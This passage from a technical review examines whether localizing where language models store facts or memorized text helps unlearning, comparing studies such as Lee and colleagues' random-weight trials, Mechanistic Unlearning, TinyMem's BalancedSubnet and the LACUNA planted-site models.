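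They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, causal tracing shows where the model's internal states carry a fact, but not necessarily where an edit will change the answer.

The erasure task measured how improbable the true answer had become, and an edit can achieve that by overriding the fact at a layer that never stored it. In the earlier two-neuron example, closing the gate would get a perfect score. So the result is good evidence that edits in many places can change the output, but it provides no evidence that they can erase the information.

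### Random weights do as well as selected ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran the trial on unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, then tried to remove a tenth of the pairs from the models. They changed only a tenth of the feed-forward neurons' output vectors $v_n$.

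Three methods selected the vectors. The Activations method multiplies the strength of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector. MemFlex selects vectors whose gradient on the forget set is large and points in a different direction from the gradient on the retain set. WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interference with the retain set.

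Unlearning methods are hard to compare at a single point, because each can forget more by damaging more. The researchers therefore mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, from all original to all unlearned, and measured forgetting and retention for each mixture. They measured both by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.75. The area under the resulting curve summarizes the trade-off. A second score measures forgetting at the point where general performance on the benchmark has fallen to 95% of its original value. Higher is better for both, so −14 beats −16:

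| Vectors changed | Llama: area | Llama: forgetting at 95% | OLMo: area | OLMo: forgetting at 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection came first in every column. The researchers tuned the learning rates until each model had forgotten almost everything, and random vectors needed a rate six times as high as the vectors selected by Activations or WAGLE. Those two methods had apparently found vectors that strongly influenced the answers, but perhaps the vectors influenced the answers that the model was supposed to keep just as strongly.

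The researchers had adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to score whole vectors, which neither was designed to do, so they also ran WAGLE in its original form, which selects 80% of individual weights. It again did slightly worse than random selection, but this is a weak test because a random 80% of the weights will on average include 80% of the ones WAGLE chose.

### What a failed trial can mean

A result like this could mean that the methods selected the wrong weights, or that it does not matter which weights unlearning changes. If a model has 1,000 vectors and 100 of them store the target, a random selection of 100 will include about 10 of the right ones. A localization method that finds 15 is better than chance, but unlearning with either selection will probably give similar results, even if changing all 100 correct vectors would have worked perfectly.

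In an ordinary model, nobody can distinguish these explanations without an answer key. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using an attribution method's results as the key only measures how far two methods agree, and both could be wrong. Successful edits aren't reliable evidence of location either. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2024), Wang and Veitch describe a case in which edits seem to strongly support a location, although the localization clearly fails.

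Lee and colleagues tried to remove the first explanation by choosing the storage site themselves:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set only. This is the model that perfect unlearning should produce.
2. They picked a random tenth of the output vectors as the target region and trained the model on the forget set, changing only that region.
3. They picked another random tenth from outside the target region.
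4. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by changing the target region and once by changing the other region.

They did this with four unlearning methods: RMU, a version of gradient ascent that gives more weight to confident predictions, and two methods adapted from preference training, one of which teaches the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". The correct region had no significant advantage on either score, for either model with any of the methods (every p-value was above 0.3). For one of the preference methods on Llama, the area was 0.619 with the correct region and 0.625 with the wrong one. A test on 2,025 invented personal records gave the same result. The researchers conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of parameters.

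That conclusion holds for the scores they used, but those scores can't detect erasure. When unlearning changed only the wrong region, every vector in the target region kept its values from training on the forget set, so the information was still in the weights. This is suppression by Deeb and Roger's definition, even when the score is good.

The outputs can still match, as a small example shows. Suppose a prompt activates two neurons with strength 1, and their output values are 0 and 1, which add up to 1. Learning a fact changes the first value from 0 to 3, so the sum becomes 4. Unlearning in the right place resets the first value to 0, which brings the sum back to 1. Changing the second value from 1 to −2 also brings the sum back to 1, but this is the wrong place, and the first value is still 3. Lee and colleagues found something similar in Llama. They trained the vectors directly to make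 each feed-forward block's output match that of the model that had never seen the forget set, and changing the wrong region worked about as well as changing the right one.

Copying the old values back into the target region would have restored the ideal model exactly, so a harmless change existed, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison of two copies of a checkpoint. None of the four methods found it, and no change to the wrong region could have restored the model exactly. A developer who knows the location still has to find the right values, and the unlearning methods only look for values that change the output. Knowing where a text is stored may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for erasing it precisely.

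The experiment also can't show whether it matters which layer unlearning changes, because the target and control regions were both scattered at random over all the layers. The researchers used short invented facts that they had trained into a frozen model, and they say it is unclear whether the result carries over to models in which all the weights could change during training.

### Targeting the lookup instead of the output

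In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) got much better results by changing which components they looked for. Like Meng and colleagues, they assume that a model recalls a fact in two stages. Feed-forward blocks first look up information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, and later components extract it to produce the next word. Methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to pick those in the extraction stage, because they are closest to the output.

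To find the lookup stage, they used 1,567 athletes from three sports. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state after each layer to predict the athlete's sport. Accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, so they selected the feed-forward blocks in those layers.

This doesn't work for facts with thousands of possible answers, so for CounterFact, a set of varied facts, they used activation patching in two steps. They first found components that directly changed the answer's score and treated these as the extraction stage. Then they looked for feed-forward blocks that influenced the answer through those components.

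In one test, they made the models forget every basketball player's sport. The forget loss was $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sport. It is 2.3 when $p=0.9$ and only 0.01 when $p=0.01$, so unlike plain gradient ascent it stops pushing once the answer has become improbable. Two further terms protected the other athletes and general text. These are the results in percent:

| Weights changed | Basketball players, usual prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | General knowledge test |
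|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward weights | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

(Attribution patching is a faster approximation of activation patching that uses gradients.)

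The first row is a clear case of suppression. The model never gave the right sport in the format used for unlearning but still picked it 76.7% of the time in a multiple-choice question. Changing the lookup layers worked in both formats, though its multiple-choice result was only modestly better than that of changing all the weights (11.0% against 19.6%). With four sports to choose from, a model that knew nothing would pick basketball about a quarter of the time, so 11% may mean that the model had learned to avoid the right answer, which would itself reveal information about that answer.

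The random baseline is less convincing than Lee and colleagues' because updating random weights barely made the model forget anything. Guo and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for causal tracing and reused it for random weights, which may have needed a higher one.

### Evidence from relearning and from inside the model

Unlike the trials above, Guo and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten facts. They first edited the model to give the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained it on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits to weights chosen by causal tracing, compared with only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

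This supports the idea that the lookup layers are closer to the storage site than the weights chosen by tracing. It doesn't show that researchers need to find those layers, because although they still did best in the full comparison, changing all weights, all feed-forward weights or a random selection was "competitive". The test on CounterFact was inconclusive because at most 7% of the facts returned after any edit.

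The internal evidence is similar. After edits guided by output effects, classifiers could still identify the athletes' true sports from the early layers almost perfectly. After edits to the lookup layers, they identified the new, false sport earlier and more consistently. In Gemma 2 9B, though, changing all the weights or random feed-forward blocks worked about as well as editing the lookup layers.

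Guo and colleagues trained a mask that edits CounterFact facts by switching weights off. When the mask could use any weight in the model, it removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and only 0.10% of those in the lookup blocks. Training based on the model's output apparently tends to interfere near the output, which may explain why ordinary unlearning ends in suppression.

The study therefore gives good reason to avoid some locations, but weaker reason to think that precise localization helps. It also targeted large parts of the model. The lookup blocks for one set of CounterFact facts contained about 1.1 billion weights, and the sports experiments targeted the same few layers for every athlete. Knowing the stage at which a model looks up facts helped, but the method did not require locating individual facts.

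Hong and colleagues' *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also judges unlearning by what remains inside the model. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, existing methods left traces of the knowledge that an attacker could exploit. Hong and colleagues then aimed unlearning at the feed-forward blocks that contained the traces, but found no method that removed them without an oracle, meaning information a developer wouldn't normally have. Their result fits the controlled experiment with planted facts, where the usual methods didn't make the right change even when aimed at the right location.

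### TinyMem and BalancedSubnet

All of these trials concern facts. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) instead tested the removal of memorized sequences. They built TinyMem, a set of small, quick-to-train GPT-2-style models, to compare many methods on text they knew the models had memorized. Some models learned number sequences that follow a rule, such as adding the same amount at each step, and others learned Wikipedia text.

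The researchers planted two kinds of sequence. In a noise sequence, they shifted the numbers at randomly chosen positions by 1, so 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 might become 3, 6, 9, 12, 14, 18. The model has memorized the sequence if it continues the start of the clean version with the altered numbers. In a backdoor sequence, every token after a trigger is the same. With 12 as the trigger and 5 as the repeated token, the same example would become 3, 6, 9, 12, 5, 5. A model can't produce either kind of continuation by generalizing, because both break the original sequence's rule.

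BalancedSubnet, the most successful of the five unlearning methods that the researchers introduced, searches for a small set of weights to delete. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Keep the trained weights fixed and attach a trainable mask that marks each weight as selected or not selected.
2. Adjust the mask so that it selects weights the model needs to produce the memorized sequences. A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the method uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the choice as a smooth one when it calculates the gradient.
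3. Penalize the mask for selecting weights that the model also needs for other sequences.
4. Keep the selection small, and when training is finished, set the selected weights to zero.

The third step distinguishes BalancedSubnet from a simpler method called Subnet. Suppose three weights have importance scores of 5, 4 and 2 for the memorized sequences and 5, 0 and 0 for everything else. If each method may delete two weights, Subnet deletes the first and second because they have the highest scores for memorization, but losing the first also harms the model's performance on other text. BalancedSubnet's penalty subtracts the second set of scores from the first, leaving 0, 4 and 2, so it deletes the second and third weights.

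The table shows results for the four-layer Wikipedia model. The memorization columns give the percentage of planted sequences that the model could still reproduce:

| Method | Noise: memorized | Noise: perplexity | Backdoor: memorized | Backdoor: perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 13.1 | 56.9 | 100.0 | 63.2 |
| Deleting neurons found by integrated gradients | 0.0 | 64.5 | 100.0 | 63.1 |
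| Subnet | 0.0 | 60.4 | 96.8 | 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.0 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 71.9 |
| Further training on clean data | 0.0 | 51.7 | 0.0 | 57.6 |

Of the eleven unlearning methods, only BalancedSubnet removed the backdoor from this model, and it raised perplexity by 14%. Subnet failed, though it differs from BalancedSubnet mainly in the penalty. Finding the weights that matter for a memorized sequence was therefore not enough, and the method also had to account for what else those weights did. This fits Lee and colleagues' results, in which changing vectors with a strong influence on the target worked no better than changing random ones.

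The last row counts against the claim that removal depends on localization. The researchers trained the model further on the data that contained no planted sequences, without searching for any weights. Both kinds of sequence disappeared and perplexity improved. This took about 3,650 seconds in the noise case, against 93 for BalancedSubnet, and four times as long as BalancedSubnet in the backdoor case. The difference is only in computing time, though for a large model it could decide which method is practical. The result also fits the Hubble experiments, in which models lost material that stopped appearing in training.

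All the figures are based on outputs, so they can't show whether either approach erased the sequences. Planted noise is also more like a wrong label than a paragraph of prose. Sakarvadia and colleagues also applied their methods to Pythia models and real memorized text, and found that deleting individual weights reduced recitation more than deleting whole neurons. Merullo and colleagues' later test of BalancedSubnet on OLMo-2 is consistent with the toy-model results.

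### Stress tests on memorized passages

A passage can seem to be gone only because every test prompt starts at the same point in it. Huang and colleagues checked for this with three unlearning methods, including Stoehr and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning. After unlearning, they started prompts at different points in the passage and measured how many tokens the model reproduced.

Under the stress tests, the average match rose from 19 to 35 tokens for one method, from 23 to 36 for another and from 4 to 14 for the third. The share of passages that the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56% for the two methods with the longer matches.

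These tests used only prompts, with no retraining, so someone without access to the weights could have recovered the text. Limiting unlearning to a small set of weights evidently didn't prevent this. A likely reason is that unlearning trained the model to stop reciting the passage after a particular beginning, and the gradients selected weights that respond to that beginning. Training the model to unlearn the passage from many starting points might work better, with or without localization. The multiple-choice results for basketball players show the same weakness for facts.

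### Components that change during training

There is another way for a trial to fail even though the localization was correct. Training can change which components matter, so that the map is out of date before unlearning has finished. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed this process in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while fine-tuning them on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment analysis. At each stage, they found the circuit for the task, meaning the weight matrices and the connections between them that contribute most to the answer. They measured its movement by adding up the changes in the effect of every connection $e$:

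$$\mathrm{CD}=\sum_e\big|I_\theta(e)-I_{\theta'}(e)\big|,$$

where $I$ is how much the output changes when they patch that connection. If three connections start with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and end with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the distance is 0.8, although the total effect is still 1.

Circuits moved during training, even for examples that the model had answered with 100% accuracy from the start. Attention components moved much more than feed-forward ones. Training only the 800 components in the original arithmetic circuit worked better than training everything. It worked no better than training 800 random components with the same proportion of attention and feed-forward weights, so the benefit apparently came from training fewer components.

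They then compared two unlearning tasks. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of potentially hazardous biology, which they expected to depend mainly on feed-forward components. Induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the prompt, depends mainly on attention. Forgetting is 1 minus accuracy on the target task, and retention is accuracy on a separate set of science questions:

| Components changed | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
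|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Original circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Chen and colleagues argue that localization seems to work in published unlearning studies because those studies mostly target knowledge, and the feed-forward components that hold it stay where they are. The results fit this explanation but only weakly support it. For biology, the circuit beat random components by only 0.020 on forgetting and 0.016 on retention, and changing the whole model preserved slightly more. If the explanation is right, that is fairly encouraging for removing verbatim text, because the experiments with frozen attention suggest that feed-forward weights can store most of it.

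The researchers also tried locating the circuit after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, then went back to the original weights and trained only those components. This gave clearly better results than training the original circuit, but it requires training the model once just to find out which components to train. It could also mislead an unlearning method. The unrestricted mask in Guo and colleagues' experiment concentrated on extraction heads, so a trial run without restrictions might identify the components that suppress a passage most easily, which may not be the ones that store it.

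## Tests in models whose storage site is known

Researchers don't know where an ordinary model stores a passage, so they can't check whether a localization method has found the right neurons. Agreement with a second method doesn't settle the question, because both methods could share a bias. The high-scoring neurons in Balogh's test of GPT-2, for example, made common words more likely. If two methods both favour neurons like these, they could agree on 90 of 100 neurons even if none of those neurons stored the passage.

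Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing the weights first and then training the model so that only those weights can learn the text. Dankers and Titov chose pairs of layers, and Lee and colleagues chose a tenth of the feed-forward output vectors. Two other studies chose single neurons or single weights scattered across the whole network, one to test localization methods and the other to test where unlearning methods make their changes.

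### Sentences written into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. Their GPT-2 and Pythia models had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on text from before 2021. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its feed-forward neurons at random, and trained only the output vectors of those neurons on the sentence. They stopped when the loss on the sentence fell below 0.05, which means a typical probability of 0.95 for each correct token.

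A localization method then receives the model and the sentence, and names a fixed share of the neurons in every layer. If $\Gamma$ is the set of planted neurons and $\hat\Gamma$ the set that the method names, its recall is

$$\frac{|\Gamma\cap\hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}.$$

The smallest model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so a storage site made up of 0.1% of them contains about 37 neurons. A method that selects three neurons per layer and finds 22 of the 37 has a recall of 59%. If it selects 15 per layer, its recall may rise to 94%, but about 145 of the 180 selected neurons are then outside the site.

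Three of the five methods in the comparison score each neuron separately. Zero-out switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises. Integrated gradients was used to find BERT's knowledge neurons. Lee and colleagues later tested Activations, among other methods, on unlearning.

The other two methods come from pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by removing parts it can do without. They leave the weights unchanged and multiply each neuron's activation by an adjustable mask value $m_n$. Slimming looks for the mask that minimizes

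$$L(x;m)+\lambda\sum_n |m_n|,$$

where the first term is the loss on the sentence and the second is a charge for every neuron that stays active. A neuron keeps a high mask value only if the model needs it for the sentence. Hard Concrete works similarly but pushes the values close to 0 or 1, because the final selection either includes a neuron or leaves it out.

This table gives the recall in percent when the site contained 0.1% of the neurons and each method also named 0.1%:

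| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All the methods did far better than chance, and the two pruning methods found roughly half of the planted neurons in most models. Chang and colleagues think the pruning methods did best because they adjust all the mask values together, while the others score each neuron separately. In the earlier example of two neurons that back each other up, each scores only 0.05 by itself, but removing both would make the model lose the answer. The pruning methods were also fast. For one passage in the largest model, Slimming took about 12 seconds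 and Hard Concrete about a minute, compared with 43 minutes for integrated gradients and 8.5 hours for Zero-out.

The researchers acknowledge that some of the neurons they trained may not contribute to the sentence at all, so a method with 50% recall may have missed less than half of the stored information. This may be why recall was lower with larger sites. In the largest model, when the site contained 1% of the neurons and Hard Concrete selected 1%, it found only 37% of the site's neurons.

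### A bias towards the lower layers

The planted neurons were also easier to find because the methods selected the same share of neurons in every layer, and the researchers had scattered the planted neurons over all the layers. When the methods instead ranked all the neurons in the model together, they mostly selected neurons in the lower layers. Recall fell from 13.8% to 2.5% for integrated gradients in GPT-2 XL, and from 46.4% to 28.7% for Hard Concrete in the largest model.

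The planted neurons weren't concentrated in the lower layers, so the preference for those layers came from the methods or from the way information flows through a transformer. High scores in the lower layers therefore aren't enough to show that a text is stored there, and this is a reason to be careful with gradient-based evidence about where verbatim text is stored. The preference can't fully explain Stoehr and colleagues' finding, because they compared memorized with non-memorized passages and it would affect both.

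### Deleting neurons for text learned in training

A sentence memorized during a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to locate than one memorized during ordinary training. Chang and colleagues therefore ran a companion test on passages that the models had memorized in their original training, 505 for each of the two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. For Pythia, they used a 32-token prompt and a 48-token continuation.

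Since the true sites are unknown here, the test is indirect. The researchers switched off the neurons that a method identified for one passage, then measured how well the model still predicted that passage and the other memorized ones. They supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step, so one mistake couldn't make all the later tokens wrong. They excluded the bottom layer because switching off neurons there damaged all the memorized text.

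These are the changes in accuracy for Pythia 6.9B, in percentage points:

| Method | Target passage, 0.1% off | Other passages, 0.1% off | Target passage, 0.5% off | Other passages, 0.5% off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard Concrete | −29.2 | −3.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −24.1 | −4.2 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −16.9 | −2.3 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −11.5 | −2.5 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
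| Random | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Hard Concrete did the most damage to both the target and the other memorized passages. With 0.5% of the neurons, it raised perplexity on ordinary text by 0.52, or about 10%. Integrated gradients did less damage to other text, largely because it removed less of the target. When the two methods had similar effects on the target, with Hard Concrete using 0.1% of the neurons and integrated gradients 0.5%, Hard Concrete did slightly less damage to the other passages.

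The planted sentences and the deletion test rank the five methods in only roughly the same order, although Chang and colleagues report that the order is the same. In the largest model, Activations found more of the 0.1% planted neurons than integrated gradients did, but switching off the neurons that integrated gradients identified had more effect on the target.

The side effects mainly involved related text. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address also impaired recall of other addresses, and switching off those for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible affected recall of the other two. Hard Concrete selected some of the same neurons for the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. Either the method failed to separate related memories or the model uses the same neurons for both. The model could have learned several famous quotations together from web pages that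 collect them. The researchers do not settle which explanation is right, and they add that it is debatable whether related passages should count as text to preserve.

The method's objective could account for some of the overlap. Hard Concrete selects neurons that help with the target, with no penalty for choosing ones that also matter for other text. Subnet, a simpler version of BalancedSubnet, had the same weakness in the TinyMem experiments, and adding a penalty for shared weights made removal much more selective. The deletion test therefore can't show that memorized passages are inseparable. *LACUNA* cites it as evidence that the neurons identified for memorized sequences are largely shared. That overstates the results, because even with Hard Concrete at 0.5%, the target lost about four times as much accuracy as the other passages.

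The researchers also compared switching off a few neurons in each of 47 layers of GPT-2 XL with switching off the same total, about 300, in a single layer. Spreading the deletions was much more effective. With Zero-out and Activations, it was also more effective than switching off five times as many neurons in one layer, except in the bottom layers, where the deletions impaired recall of all the memorized text. They conclude that the model distributes a passage over many layers, with a few important neurons in each. This agrees with Dankers and Titov's layer-replacement results, though a deletion test can't distinguish neurons that store a passage from neurons that help to retrieve it.

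### Personal data in separate groups of weights

Chang and colleagues tested how well methods find a storage site but did not test unlearning. *LACUNA* provides models and data for measuring whether an unlearning method changes the weights that hold its target. Its training was also meant to be more realistic than that of Chang and colleagues, who trained only the chosen neurons, one sentence at a time, with no ordinary text alongside.

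They started from OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and continued training on about 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about the same people. There were 1,200 personal profiles, presented in texts such as encyclopedia-style articles, forum posts and sales listings. The researchers divided the profiles into six groups. For a text $x$ about someone in group $g$, the update was, in simplified form,

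$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,m_g\odot\nabla_\theta L(\theta;x),$$

where the mask $m_g$ is 1 for that group's own 5% of the eligible weights and 0 for all others. The six masks don't overlap. Ordinary text could change every weight.

The researchers chose each site's weights individually and at random from the attention and feed-forward weights outside the last two layers, so a site has no recognizable shape. They then used 150 of the profiles to train small added weights in the last two layers to make the models answer questions about personal details.

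The procedure barely changed the models' scores on most general benchmarks, but they memorized less of the personal data than models that could use all their weights. With sites of 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized enough for a useful test, so the sites are quite large. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a 5% site is roughly 300 million weights for 200 profiles. The experiment tests whether unlearning reaches the right region, but that region is far larger than anything one would want to remove for a single person.

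The researchers tested four kinds of information: email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers. For each kind, they used 100 profiles to forget and 100 to retain. The profiles to forget came from three groups and those to retain from the other three, so the two sets had separate storage sites.

### Three unlearning methods and an oracle

SimNPO is a version of negative preference optimization, which treats the answers to be forgotten as examples of what the model should not produce. Let $q$ be the typical probability of a token in the answer, calculated as the geometric mean over the whole answer. Leaving out a margin term, SimNPO multiplies the gradient of the average log probability by

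$$w=\frac{2q^\beta}{1+q^\beta}.$$

The researchers set $\beta$ to 10, which makes the weight about 0.52 when $q=0.9$ and 0.002 when $q=0.5$. Unlike gradient ascent, SimNPO therefore almost stops lowering the answer's probability once it is fairly low. A separate term protects the retain set. SimNPO can change any of the model's parameters, and its forget term measures only the output, so it doesn't distinguish between changing the storage site and changing something else that lowers the answer's probability.

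AlphaEdit builds on ROME, which edits the output weights $W$ of feed-forward blocks. Before applying a change $\Delta$, it multiplies the change by a projection $P$ that removes any effect on the keys $K_0$ of the facts to be preserved:

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0,\qquad\text{because } PK_0=0.$$

Suppose the protected key is $(1,0)$, so the projection keeps only the second coordinate. A target key of $(0,1)$ is unaffected, but a target key of $(1,0.1)$ is reduced to $(0,0.1)$, and the edit has to be ten times as strong to have the same effect. Similarly, questions in the same format produced overlapping internal states in the experiment, and AlphaEdit couldn't forget one set of answers while keeping the other. The researchers applied it to layers 4 to 8 based on earlier work with the method, without running causal tracing on their own models.

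As in Lee and colleagues' trial, MemFlex compares gradients on the forget and retain sets, but here it selects whole modules instead of single output vectors.

The fourth method, OracleGrad, applies ordinary gradient difference but changes only the weights in the sites of the three groups that contain the profiles to forget. Nobody could use it on an ordinary model, where those sites are unknown, but it shows how well a simple method can do when they are known.

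### Localization precision as a number

To measure localization precision, the researchers give every weight a score for how strongly unlearning changed it. They then ask how well the scores separate weights inside the site from weights outside it. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the site has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, with ties counting as half:

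$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr(s_{\text{in}}>s_{\text{out}})+\tfrac12\Pr(s_{\text{in}}=s_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose a model has five weights. Unlearning changes the two inside the site by 0.9 and 0.4, and the three outside by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each inside weight with each outside weight gives six pairs. The weight that changed by 0.9 changed more than all three outside weights, and the weight that changed by 0.4 changed more than two of them, so the AUC is $5/6\approx0.83$. A method scores 1 if it changes every weight inside the site more than any weight outside it, and about 0.5 if it changes weights without regard to the site.

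The size of a change to a weight doesn't show whether it undid what the model had learned. If a weight moved from 0.10 to 0.30 when the model memorized the profiles, unlearning could move it to 0.12 or to 0.48. Both changes are 0.18 in size, but only the first reverses the earlier one. The researchers therefore also calculated scores for reversal, and scores that compare each change with the change the same method makes in a model with no information planted in those weights. Another score combined all the others. For each method, they reported the highest AUC from any applicable score, which favours the methods under test.

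### Results for email addresses

These are the results for forgetting email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model. The second and third columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicted correctly. The fourth is the average change in percentage points on four general benchmarks, calculated from the separate results:

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | General benchmarks | Localization precision |
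|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +1.0 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −2.9 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −9.0 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.3 | 0.915 |

SimNPO works well when judged only by the forget and retain sets. But a weight inside the storage site scored higher than one outside it in only 51.5% of comparisons, so SimNPO changed the outputs while concentrating its edits only very slightly on the weights that stored the addresses. AlphaEdit did worse on both sets and left fewer correct tokens in the answers it was supposed to keep than in those it was supposed to remove.

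The oracle's precision is high because it can change only weights inside the site. Its AUC would be below 1 if some of those weights never changed, because they would tie with the unchanged weights outside. With 17% of the site unchanged, for example, the AUC would be $0.83+0.17/2=0.915$.

The figures for general performance are less exact. On three of the four benchmarks, every reported change is a multiple of 2 percentage points, which suggests that each used only about 50 questions. On the fourth, a broad knowledge test called MMLU, SimNPO lost 1.8 points in the small model and the oracle lost 1.2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO lost between 25 and 31 points, depending on the type of information, while the oracle's changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 0.7. SimNPO's precision in that model was again close to chance, between 0.512 and 0.516.

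The researchers then tried to bring the forgotten data back by repeating the training that had taught the model to answer questions, this time on personal data from outside the forget and retain sets. They asked for each forgotten detail 200 times and counted how many of the 100 profiles leaked at least once. In both model sizes, many profiles leaked email addresses after AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer did after SimNPO, and the fewest did after the oracle. This fits the prediction that changing the storage site erases information, while changes elsewhere tend to suppress it.

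### Did the location make the difference?

*LACUNA* concludes that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. The email results support this, but the results for phone numbers and driver's license numbers support it less clearly. On those, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, although its localization precision in the small model was only 0.515 for phone numbers and 0.516 for licenses, compared with 0.914 for the oracle. Even MemFlex leaked nothing in one setting, phone numbers in the larger model.

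So either an imprecise method can sometimes erase information, or the attack was too weak to show that the information remained. The second explanation is quite plausible. If the attack used the same restrictions as the original question-answering training, it changed only the last two layers, far less of the model than Deeb and Roger's retraining could change. An email address can be easier to guess than a license number, because it often contains the person's name. To know how many leaks were guesses, the researchers would need to put the same 200 questions to a model that had never trained on the profiles.

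SimNPO and the oracle often leaked the same profiles, and in one comparison of license numbers they leaked exactly the same set. The researchers suggest that some details are inherently harder to unlearn. Email addresses that are easy to guess would produce a similar overlap, but guessing is an unlikely explanation for license numbers. Both methods leaked few profiles, so the sets compared were small.

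A more basic problem is that the oracle differs from SimNPO in more than its use of the known storage site. It also has a different objective and can change only about 15% of the eligible weights, a restriction that could protect general performance wherever those weights were. The test needs a control that applies gradient difference to an equally large set of wrong weights. Lee and colleagues ran this comparison in their own models but judged the result by outputs alone. Combining their control with the resurfacing attack would show whether changing the right weights erases more than changing the same number of wrong ones.

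The choice of data also made selective forgetting easier. In each test, the details to forget and the details to retain were of different types, such as email addresses and license numbers. The researchers chose this arrangement because some methods had performed poorly when both sets contained the same type. A real deletion request would usually require a model to forget one detail and retain others of the same type. For example, if one person asks a company to remove an email address, the model should forget that address and keep its other knowledge of email addresses. The deletion tests on postal addresses suggest that methods have the most trouble with this kind of request.

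The scores also don't measure how the oracle affects other profiles stored at the same site as a forgotten person's. Each site holds the details of about 200 people, but the retain set comes entirely from other sites, so the oracle could erase everyone at the forgotten person's site and still score 100% on retention.

### A site that exists by design

The tests also put methods that look for structure at a disadvantage. AlphaEdit edits the output matrices of a few layers and MemFlex selects whole modules, while the planted sites consist of single weights scattered at random through nearly all the layers. Neither method could have matched such a site closely, even if it were good at finding storage in ordinary models. Precision was no better, however, when the researchers measured it only within the components that each method could change. In preliminary tests, models memorized about equally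 well when the sites consisted of whole attention heads and neurons. Testing the methods on those models would be fairer.

Experiments on these models also haven't shown whether better localization methods could replace the oracle. Hard Concrete found many planted neurons in Chang and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison of unlearning methods didn't include it. A useful next test would run such a search on the models with planted profiles and use its result in gradient difference. If the search recovered half of the site, the experiment would show how precise localization has to be before it helps.

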